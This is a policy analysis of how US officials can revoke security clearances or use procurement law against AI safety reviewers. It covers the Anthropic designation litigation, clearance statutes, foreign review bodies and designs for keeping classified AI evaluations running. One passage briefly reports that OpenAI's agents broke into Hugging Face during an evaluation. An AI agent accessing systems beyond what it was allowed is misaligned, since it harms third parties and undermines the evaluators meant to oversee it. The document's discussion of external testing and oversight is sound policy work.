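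### Anthropic's exclusion as a supply chain risk

Officials can also pressure a company or reviewer without changing anyone's clearance. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance in 2026, but Hegseth acted against the company through procurement law instead. The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic sold its model, not a safety review, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials might treat a reviewer.

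In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 27 February, just over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon was cutting the company off too. He then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

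In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, 17 days after it sued. On 27 August she gave it a final victory on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against its speech and denied it due process. The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then they had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and were left arguing that they could not trust a company that had been hostile in the press. Lin noted that Hegseth had suggested, days before the designation, that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security.

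The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

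On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote *Lee v. Garland*, was joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out their main grounds:

- **The statute does not require a bad motive.** It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well.
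- **Milder measures were not reasonably available.** Hegseth could make a clean break instead of reviewing each military use of Claude separately.
- **A chance to respond afterwards was enough.** The Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.
- **The Pentagon had not retaliated.** It excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed before it. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor in Anthropic's position would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

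The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, but they disagreed about why the government acted. The law Lin applied covers only an "adversary" who might subvert a system, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, which it probably would not have done if it feared sabotage. Katsas noted that before the designation the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to punish the company's opinions. Both inferences are reasonable, and neither rules out that Hegseth acted partly over the contract and partly to punish a public critic.

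The appeals court ruled for the government, but it did examine the government's motives, which under *Lee* it will not do for a clearance decision. For a safety reviewer, that difference matters more than the outcome, because an organisation can at least argue retaliation when officials use procurement law against it. However, under Katsas's reasoning, an agency that demanded control over what an evaluator published, and dropped the evaluator for refusing, could call this a contract dispute.

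The ruling on procedure could also affect clearance cases. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's lawyers say the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless because an earlier chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If judges applied that reasoning to clearances, a reviewer who had received no hearing could lose in court because officials had already made up their minds. Rao is also on the panel deciding Zaid's appeal, where the lack of any individual process is central.

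The designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the department, but not from the rest of the government. It does not stop Anthropic from giving outside reviewers access to its models. The Pentagon also could not easily use the same law against a scientist who only writes reports, because the law covers information technology products. An evaluator that supplied testing software might be more vulnerable to it. The National Law Review argues that the majority's reading could reach any supplier able to push updates to its product, which is an ordinary feature of commercial software.

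A nonprofit evaluator with 30 employees would also find it harder than Anthropic to survive such a designation, because it has far less money to absorb the losses. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges were sceptical about the harm to its reputation, because its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

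The government has more direct ways to put pressure on reviewers than revoking clearances. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, notes that the law firm orders barred the firms' lawyers from government jobs as well as contracts. An uncleared evaluator could lose its federal work under a similar order. Officials simply told CAISSI to stop publishing. This hid even its unclassified results from outsiders, which revoking clearances could not have done.

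Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Even on an expedited schedule, the panel took 200 days to rule after the suit was filed, and the Pentagon could exclude Claude throughout.

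## Can Congress or an independent body limit revocation?

Congress already limits how agencies revoke clearances, and it could go further. However, its existing laws bind agencies much more clearly than they bind the president, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far Congress may restrict him. Creating an appeals body outside his control would be even harder, because in June 2026 the Court struck down a law that protected the members of an independent commission from dismissal.

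### Section 801 of the National Security Act

Executive Order 12968 carries out an instruction from Congress. Section 801, passed in 1994 and printed in the U.S. Code under *War and National Defense*, requires the president to set minimum standards for ending the access of "employees in the executive branch" to classified information. Before an agency takes final action, it must tell the employee why and give her an adequate chance to respond to the adverse information.

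A definition elsewhere in the same part of the act counts contractors, their staff and unpaid consultants as executive branch employees, unless the president determines otherwise. The university microbiologist would therefore probably qualify while she worked for CAISSI. Mark Zaid, who used his clearance to represent private clients, fits the definition less easily.

An agency head who uses the national security exception to skip this procedure must report to the congressional intelligence committees, which lets Congress check the exception's use. If section 801 covers former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the exception against him, the committees should have received a report. If they did not, they could ask Hegseth why he skipped the usual steps.

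Section 801 gives nobody a right to sue. A person whose agency ignored it would have to sue under a more general law, and in *Lee v. Garland* the D.C. Circuit held that general laws do not mention clearances plainly enough to allow suits over clearance decisions.

It is also debatable whether the section covers revocations that the president orders himself. Congress let the president make exceptions to the rule that nobody may see classified information without a background investigation, but not to the requirement to give reasons, which suggests it expected reasons in every case. But that requirement applies before final action by "the department or agency concerned", and the government has argued that its procedural rules do not cover a president's own decisions.

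### The ban on retaliation against whistleblowers

In 2014 Congress barred agency personnel from revoking an employee's clearance in retaliation for certain lawful disclosures (50 U.S.C. 3341(j)). The law protects employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, provided they report to particular recipients, such as an inspector general. It also protects employees who testify for a whistleblower or lawfully help one.

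The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and several others filed in support of Zaid, describes the ban as expressly covering only government employees. Congress extended it in 2018 to the staff of contractors and grantees, so some outside reviewers would now qualify, though Zaid would not. The ACLU argues that Congress cannot have meant to let officials punish a whistleblower by taking away her lawyer's clearance, but a court that requires a clear statement from Congress is unlikely to extend the ban to lawyers like Zaid.

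Suppose the microbiologist works for a contractor and tells the Commerce Department's inspector general that CAISI officials ignored evidence that a model helps people make pathogens. The ban would probably protect her. It probably would not protect her if she instead published an unclassified article calling the developer's safeguards inadequate, because the public is not among the listed recipients. Reviewers are useful largely because they tell the public what they think, and the law does not protect that part of their work.

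She can appeal within the agency, but the statute does not let her take the agency's decision to court. If she wins the appeal, the agency must restore her as nearly as practicable to the position she would have held. She can also complain to the agency's inspector general under Presidential Policy Directive 19, a 2012 order that contains a similar ban, according to *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the inspectors general's website.

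Even the internal appeal can come late enough that a developer could release several models first. Under the U.S. Code (2019), nobody can appeal a suspension imposed for an investigation if it lasts a year or less, and an agency head can extend that period by certifying that the extension is necessary to prevent imminent harm.

The ban also applies to "agency personnel", and the U.S. Code's *Security clearances* defines an agency as an executive agency, a military department or part of the intelligence community. The definition does not mention the president. An official who carries out a president's retaliatory order might still break the law, but this appears to be untested.

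### The SECURE Act

Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, introduced the *SECURE Act* (H.R. 4237) on 27 June 2025, three months after the memorandum that named Zaid. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would replace "employees in the executive branch of Government" in section 801 with "individuals". Anyone who lost access, including lawyers, former officials and unpaid scientists, would then have a right to reasons and a chance to respond.

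That would settle who is covered, but the bill leaves the agency head's exception in place, creates no right to sue and does not ban revocation for a person's opinions. It also keeps the reference to action by a department or agency, so a president could still claim that his own orders fall outside it.

Its reporting duties might help outsiders more. An existing annual report to Congress would have to give the number of denials and revocations at each clearance level and, for each case, the person's employer, the reasons and the result of any appeal. Researchers could use these records to check whether critics lose clearances for conduct that agencies overlook in other people, which is mostly impossible now.

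The employer requirement could expose individuals at small organisations. If the report attributes one revocation to an evaluator with four cleared employees, colleagues could easily work out whose it was and read the reasons. The report would also miss an expert whose consultancy an agency quietly let expire, because that is not a revocation.

The bill has made no visible progress since Min introduced it. congress.wiki, which tracks legislation, lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a replacement for the next Congress.

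### Could a stronger law bind the president?

The ACLU argues that Congress and the president share power over secrets. *Egan* based the president's authority mainly on his role as commander in chief, and the ACLU points out that he does not command the Commerce or Energy Departments, which also need people with clearances. Commerce runs CAISI, and Energy runs the nuclear tests of AI models. The government can answer that the president controls both departments as head of the executive branch.

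The ACLU also relies on laws Congress has already passed. One provides for background investigations and clearance decisions for a presidential candidate's transition team before the election. If the president's power over clearances were exclusive, a president could lawfully refuse to process clearances for an opponent's team. Another law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including illegal ones.

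The ACLU concludes from these laws that Trump acted against Congress's will when he revoked Zaid's clearance. It cites Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. The ACLU accepts that Congress did not expressly protect lawyers like Zaid, and the argument would be stronger if it had.

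Louis Fisher's narrow reading of *Egan* also leaves room for Congress to restrict the president.

J. William Leonard, who oversaw the government's classification system under George W. Bush, gives further precedents in The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*. Congress regulated nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and in 1992 it set up a board to decide when agencies could postpone releasing records about President Kennedy's assassination. Leonard was an expert witness for the law firms that Trump punished, but the precedents do not depend on his opinion of Trump. Both laws regulate information, however, and regulating which people a president must trust with it goes a step further. Congress probably has its strongest claim over nuclear weapons data, because its own statute makes that information secret.

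In a brief filed in March, the Justice Department (2026) defended Trump's orders against the law firms. It said that someone must weigh the risk of giving people access to secrets, whether the decision covers one person or hundreds, and that the president has more authority to do this than any expert examiner. It also rejected complaints about missing procedure, arguing that deciding how much checking is enough means deciding how much risk to accept.

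The department also criticised the trial judges for restoring the clearances when they could have ordered an individual review of each lawyer. Three of the judges had even stopped the reviews that Trump's orders had begun.

These arguments mainly concern what courts may do when Congress has not spoken clearly. At the hearing in May, the department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, listed legislation among the remedies for abuse. But Law&Crime reports that he also compared the clearance power to the pardon power, which Congress cannot restrict. If the comparison is exact, Congress cannot limit revocation by legislation either.

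Executive branch lawyers have taken a similar view under presidents of both parties. In 1996, under Bill Clinton, the Justice Department advised that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to pass classified information to its members without authorisation. George W. Bush objected to provisions on classified information in signing statements, which presidents issue when they sign bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) adds that in 2017 Trump objected in nearly identical language to a requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice of new special access programmes.

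The Supreme Court's remarks support both sides. In a 1973 case about records of a nuclear test, it suggested that Congress could "certainly" set its own classification procedures, subject to executive privilege. It has also repeatedly said that the president's power over secrets does not depend on a grant from Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted that the court had never directly decided how far Congress may go. Neither *Lee* nor the 2025 rulings tested a statute written to restrict the president.

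A law that requires reasons for revoking a clearance is the easiest to defend, because the president can still decide whom to trust. A law that forbids revocation for a particular motive, such as punishing criticism, is harder to defend, because someone has to examine the president's reasons. A law that keeps a person's access open against the president's wishes is the most likely to fail, because Congress would then be deciding, at least for a time, who sees classified information.

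### Independent appeals in Britain and Canada

The US already has appeal boards that can decide a clearance case, but they work for the government that revoked the clearance. DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* states that an appeal board's ruling is final and that a person who loses must wait a year before an employer can sponsor a new application. The ACLU of the District of Columbia describes the case of J.M., a federal contract employee whose clearance was revoked when she transitioned from male to female. She appealed in 2008, and a second panel finally rejected her appeal in August 2011, reasoning that any doubt must favour national security.

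Britain and Canada have review bodies that are more independent, but neither can order the government to restore a clearance.

Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel, created in 1997, hears people in the public and private sectors whose clearance has been refused or withdrawn and who have exhausted their own organisation's appeals. It does not hear applicants for new jobs. The panel can recommend that the decision stand or be overturned, and it can comment on the procedure, but the head of the department decides.

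In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed a tribunal to use secret evidence in hearing an immigration officer's claim that the Home Office had withdrawn his clearance because of his race and religion. A special advocate, a lawyer with a clearance, could challenge that evidence on his behalf but could not tell him what it was. In Washington, *Lee* bars a comparable claim before any evidence is heard.

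Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which replaced an earlier committee in 2019, takes complaints from people who lose or are refused a federal job or government contract solely because of a clearance decision. An unpaid adviser would probably not qualify. The agency can read nearly everything the departments hold, apart from cabinet secrets, and it reports its findings and recommendations.

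The limits of that power became clear in the case of Robert Thomson, who needed a clearance for a job at Canada's Department of Agriculture. The earlier committee investigated and recommended that he receive one, but the deputy minister refused. In *Thomson v. Canada* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a recommendation is advice, so the deputy minister was free to reject it. When Parliament created the new agency, it again granted only the power to recommend.

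An independent body's advice can still help, because an official who overrules it has to explain why someone who read the same secret file disagreed. A department head who cares about his reputation may avoid that, but the need to explain would have less effect on a president who has publicly said he wants a critic's clearance revoked. In Zaid's case, there was also no file for an independent body to read.

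### Appeal officers after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress could try to combine the independence of the Canadian agency with the binding decisions of the American boards, but that will be difficult after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without claiming inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion (Mayer Brown, 2026), holding that the commissioners' protection from removal without cause violated the separation of powers. He overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which Congress had relied when it created many independent agencies. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes his central principle: "Subordinates who exercise the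 President's power are subject to removal by him."

The ruling strikes down only the commission's own provision, but FindLaw notes that the court's reasoning casts doubt on similar protections at many other commissions. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, carry no executive power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that, in a separate case on the same day, the court held that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before Trump dismissed her. Protection against dismissal can therefore still work where the court accepts it.

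A new commission with the power to overrule clearance decisions would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because deciding who may see the government's secrets looks like executive power, and under *Egan* that power belongs to the president. Judges who hear individual appeals inside a department are in a different position because they are subordinate officials with narrow duties, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court let Congress protect such an official from dismissal without good cause. *Slaughter* concerned agency leaders, so the Court did not have to decide whether appeal judges can be protected, though its reasoning gives the government an argument against protecting them too.

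A panel that only gives advice would have a stronger argument that it exercises no executive power, but it would have no more authority than the Canadian agency.

Appeal officers also need clearances to read the files. If the president could not dismiss an appeal officer, he could revoke her clearance instead, and she would be unable to do her job. Federal judges appointed by the president avoid both problems because they have life tenure and do not need clearances. If Congress wants someone the president cannot remove to make a decision that binds him, it will probably have to send these cases to the courts and say so plainly.

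### What each limit would have changed for Mark Zaid

The table assumes that Congress has passed each limit on its own, that the limit expressly applies to the president, and that the courts have upheld it.

| Limit | What would have changed for Zaid | What it would not have done |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons and a chance to reply | The government would have had to name a security concern, or admit it had none, before ending his access | Prevented a revocation based on a plausible pretext |
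| Ban on viewpoint as a ground | He could have sued under a statute, with Trump's remarks as evidence of the motive | Restored his access while he proved the motive |
| Access pending appeal | He could have kept reading his clients' files | Decided whether he should have a clearance |
| Notice to Congress | The committees could have demanded an explanation | Restored his access, or revealed much, since the memorandum was public |
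| Fast court route | With a 30-day deadline, a ruling by 20 June 2025 and not 23 December | Told the judge what counts as an unlawful reason |

Requiring written reasons would have intruded least on the president's power. It would also have mattered more for Zaid than for most people, because no agency had assessed him. An agency that expected a challenge could prepare a better file, so the SECURE Act might have improved his position without changing the result.

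A ban on revoking clearances because of viewpoint would address what happened to him, but it is difficult to draft. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao asked whether a president could deny clearances to people who had expressed support for Hezbollah or Hamas, and Paul Clement, the law firms' lawyer, agreed that he could. Rao replied that courts could not then permit discrimination against those supporters while forbidding it against political partisans. Congress could address this by protecting criticism of officials, policies or companies and leaving the existing rules on support for terrorism alone. The law could also specifically ban revoking a safety reviewer's clearance because of her professional findings.

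She would still have to prove the motive. The ACLU could point to unusually good evidence in another case. Trump suspended the clearances at the law firm Paul Weiss, then restored them a week later because the firm had settled, and nobody claimed its lawyers had become more trustworthy. A reviewer who lost her clearance in an ordinary letter would have no comparable evidence.

Letting people keep their access during an appeal would have helped Zaid most, but it would also do the most harm if the government is right about someone. Congress has so far not required it. The whistleblower law directs agencies, where practicable, to let people who allege reprisal keep their "government employment status" during an appeal, but not their access to secrets, according to the U.S. Code. A narrower version could let a reviewer finish assessing her current model under supervision, unless an agency head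 certified a specific danger. That would still let Congress overrule the president on who sees secrets, so it would face the most serious constitutional challenge.

Notice to Congress would have done little for Zaid, because Trump announced that revocation himself. It would be more useful to a reviewer whom an agency removed quietly. The congressional committees could compare her case with others or ask to see the report that preceded her removal. Their members can read the classified file without clearances, but they cannot restore her access. A committee led by the president's party also might not want to ask for the file.

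In disputes over certain intelligence records, section 706 of the National Security Act already has judges examine classified material in private and, as far as practicable, settle the facts from sworn written statements. Congress could copy that procedure in a clearance law and add a deadline for the court's ruling. With a 30-day deadline, a reviewer who sued on the day she lost her access might be back in time for the developer's next model, but not for a model that evaluators have only 10 to 14 days to test.

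## How could AI review continue after a reviewer loses a clearance?

When a reviewer loses her clearance, the rest of her panel can usually keep working if only part of the review needed classified information and someone else is ready to take over that part. The arrangements below reduce how much of a review depends on the president's power over clearances, without changing that power.

### Splitting the review

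In a split review, all reviewers examine the unclassified evidence, while a small cleared group examines the rest and reports its findings in a form the whole panel can read.

Most of the evidence is unclassified. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a nearly finished model could not have caught incidents like this because they began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. A company can show records of its procedures and controls to a reviewer who has no clearance.

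Tests of weapons and hacking capabilities are the main exception. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission on the administration's AI policy, warned that some of these tests would "likely overlap heavily with sensitive or classified information". METR wanted federal specialists in chemical and nuclear threats to share their expertise with CAISI's parent institute.

Suppose the microbiologist belongs to the cleared group. The panel could proceed as follows:

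1. The panel lists every question it wants to answer and marks those that need classified information.
2. Before testing starts, the cleared group and a government classification officer agree on a reporting form. It might give the number of tasks, the number of dangerous answers, their severity on a fixed scale and the group's confidence.
3. The cleared group runs the tests and fills in the form.
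4. The officer checks that the form contains no secrets and releases it, whether or not the result is favourable.
5. The full panel writes the report and lists the questions nobody answered.

The second step matters because an official who has already seen a bad result may find a reason to withhold it. If the panel has published the blank form, readers will at least notice if no completed version appears.

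The uncleared members still cannot check the results on the form. Suppose it shows 30 tasks and no dangerous answers. A statistician on the panel can work out that a model that fails one task in ten would still pass all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, so the result does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. That calculation assumes the 30 tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter, and she cannot tell whether they were too easy or whether the scorers missed a dangerous answer. The form might look the same if officials had replaced the microbiologist with someone more lenient.

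### Reserves, institutions and fixed terms

A panel could keep reserve reviewers who already have clearances and have agreed to step in, because vetting takes too long to start only when a replacement is needed. To justify clearing reserves in advance, the panel could give them regular work, such as rescoring a sample of the answers from each test.

An agency can also appoint an institution, such as a university or laboratory, and let it choose who does the work. If one scientist loses her clearance, the institution sends another. Officials could still refuse to clear the replacement, but they could not pick a friendlier one. But the president would then have a single organisation to target.

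Fixed terms help prevent an agency from removing a reviewer by letting her consultancy expire, which is the least visible way to do it. If the microbiologist had a three-year term, an agency that wanted her gone sooner would have to make a decision that she and the panel could see. The term would not protect her clearance, so the agency could still revoke it and leave her in her post without access to the classified material she needed to review.

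### The ten-person panel with reserves

In the earlier example, four of ten reviewers had clearances and each classified test needed three cleared reviewers, so two revocations stopped the tests. With two cleared reserves, stopping the tests would take 4 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 4 revocations.

An order like the one against Chris Krebs's employer is different because it suspends every clearance at an organisation at once. The table assumes that the original four work for one employer, except in the last row.

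| Arrangement | Cleared people | After two named revocations | After an order against one employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserves | 4 | 2 left; tests stop | 0 left; tests stop |
| Two reserves at the same employer | 6 | 4 left; tests continue | 0 left; tests stop |
| Two reserves at a second employer | 6 | 4 left; tests continue | 2 left if the order hits the main employer; tests stop |
| Six people spread evenly over three employers | 6 | 4 left; tests continue | 4 left; tests continue |

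Two reserves at a separate employer are not enough, because the tests need three people. The panel would need a third reserve there, or it could spread its cleared members more evenly. In the last row, a second employer order would still stop the tests.

The Krebs order did not define which organisations counted as "associated" with him, so an administration could argue that serving on the same panel is enough. One order could then reach all three employers. A president could also name all six people in one memorandum, as Trump named 15 in March 2025. Reserves work better against an agency that removes people one at a time, because a president would have to punish more people but could still do it with a single document.

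The unclassified work continues in every row, as long as the developer still cooperates. Split review is therefore the only one of these measures that allows some review to continue after the president removes every cleared reviewer.

### Publishing removals and unfinished tests

A panel could commit to reporting, on fixed dates, how many of its cleared seats are filled, why any became vacant, and which tests remain unfinished. The reports need not name a reviewer who lost a clearance, since that person may not want it known, although colleagues in a group of four could probably guess. Fixed dates help because officials could press a panel to skip a one-off notice, but readers would notice a missing quarterly statement.

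The loss of a clearance is not usually secret, and the statement would leave out classified results and any official reasons that were classified.

Some evaluators have recently gained similar rights from developers. Anthropic has given six METR researchers nearly the same access as its employees and waived its right to block their publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

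OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will list the questions it could not assess, according to its announcement, which TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

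These agreements cover company secrets, so a panel that also did classified work would need the government to accept a similar clause. An administration that wanted to remove critics quietly would have a strong reason to refuse. The panel's agreement with the developer could still require reports of unfinished tests.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would make part of this compulsory. It would require the largest developers to hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, who would have to describe any material limit on their scope, access or information. The public version of their reports could leave out a confidential annex, but it would have to describe what kind of material was left out and why.

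### Three American precedents

Courts face a similar problem when a criminal case involves secrets. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides which classified evidence the defence may use. Defence lawyers generally need clearances to read it, and the judge can forbid them to share it with their own client. The government may offer a summary instead, but only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the attorney general refuses to disclose evidence that the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges.

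In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica charged over the Iran-Contra affair. Attorney General Dick Thornburgh had refused to allow the disclosure of classified information that the judge considered necessary for the defence.

An AI panel has no judge, but it can penalize secrecy through its own rules. If the cleared group could not finish a test, the panel would record the question as unanswered, and a contract would bar the developer from claiming that the model had passed. The contract would not bind the government, which could still praise the model.

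A second precedent comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests and normally hears only from the government. In 2015 Congress required the presiding judges to designate at least five outsiders who could advise the court. The court must appoint one in cases that raise a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The outsiders must be eligible for access to classified information, and they can see it only to the extent that national security allows.

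These advisers have influenced some rulings. In 2018 the court heard from several of them and found fault with the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications. An appeals court upheld part of that ruling in 2019, and the government changed the rules. In January 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's plans for correcting errors in its surveillance applications. Trump attacked the choice on Twitter, but Kris filed his assessment and the court ordered further changes that March.

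The court has a pool of reserve advisers, and officials under the president do not choose who is in it. An AI panel could copy both features, for example by letting a scientific academy choose its members. But the executive controls the advisers' clearances, and a president who revoked all of them would leave the court with nobody to appoint until others were cleared. Kris's case shows only that one adviser finished his work despite the president's hostility.

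Members of Congress are the hardest reviewers to remove because they need no clearance. The Senate Intelligence Committee used its access to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, though its staff, who reviewed more than six million pages of records, did need clearances. The committee voted in April 2014 to release a summary and published about 500 pages that December, after months of argument with the executive branch over redactions. The full report, of more than 6,700 pages, remains classified. This was effectively a split review, and an AI developer could release several models during a delay that long.

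A cleared reader may also be unable to correct a false statement in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from his committee work that this was wrong but could not say so publicly. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. The public learned about the collection of phone records that June from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

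Members could read the NSA's assessments of AI models and ask why a reviewer was no longer on a panel. Few could judge whether a biological test was well designed, and the experts who could advise them would need clearances.

### Proposals for clearing AI reviewers

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal with how people get access to classified AI work. None of the prominent ones explains how a reviewer would keep that access if the president wanted her removed.

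In its 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic asked for faster clearances for industry professionals and classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies. These changes would help a company replace an employee who lost access, but they would not help outside reviewers. METR's submission relied on experts inside the government, who are no safer from losing their clearances. Vinh Nguyen lost his even though the head of his agency tried to protect him.

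The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, including ones run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University, to check the classified benchmarks. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The centres already do national security work, so they could probably replace a scientist who lost a clearance easily. However, they depend on the government for both funding and clearances, and a centre that fears losing its Pentagon contract may not defend a critic.

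In his September 2026 essay *send them in*, Leicht suggests turning some independent evaluators into such centres. He argues that their expertise would survive a dispute between departments because outside organisations can work with whichever department ends up in charge of AI policy. He also warns against relying on a single organisation. Using several would be a sensible protection against an order like the one against Krebs's employer.

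Leicht's plan would begin with a request from the White House rather than a law, and he accepts that this leaves much to the executive. Having several government partners would help an evaluator if one agency turned against it, but not if the president did, because a president's orders apply to every agency. Since evaluators would enter companies at the administration's request, the administration could also ask companies to remove them.

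Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor could lose its licence only under rules set by the Commerce Department. The bill would require revocation after certain findings, including a misleading plan or a loss of independence from the AI industry. An assessor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That exception would give assessors a reason to report problems. But the official issuing the licences would answer to the president, and the bill's rules on assessors do not mention clearances.

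The bill would let an assessor subcontract specialised work, which could include classified tests. If the president suspended the subcontractor's clearances, the assessor would have to disclose the gap. The assessor would also remain fully responsible for the subcontractor's work, even if its own staff could not read it.

In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration whether independent experts would take part in its classified AI reviews, according to Campus Technology. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

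### Objections

**Cost.** Reserve reviewers cost money while they wait, and their employers usually need facility clearances too. The Federation of American Scientists says the research centres it proposes using already have secure buildings and technical staff. Its *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes that the Pentagon test shared secure offices for small businesses and universities with cleared staff. These offices could let several small evaluators supply one or two reviewers each, as in the last row of the table. But if they all used the same office, closing it would stop all of them.

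Every extra person who reads secrets adds some risk of a leak, and evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

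Split review limits this risk, because six of the ten reviewers never see anything classified. Reserves add two people with clearances, but holding a clearance doesn't by itself give someone access to secrets. The government could show them only the answers they rescore, and the rest when they replace someone. They would then need some time to catch up, which is a drawback in a ten-day test.

Split review fails if officials classify most of the evidence. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that a secret cyber benchmark makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the executive order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office any role. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders do not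 know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound.

The problem could spread beyond cyber tests. CAISSI's latest agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Officials may classify the results of these tests even if similar tests on the company's computers would produce only proprietary information. A panel can limit this problem by first running as many tests as possible on the company's computers.

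The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. It also lets people with authorised access challenge a classification. The microbiologist could no longer use that procedure after losing her access, so one of her cleared colleagues or a reserve would have to make the challenge for her.

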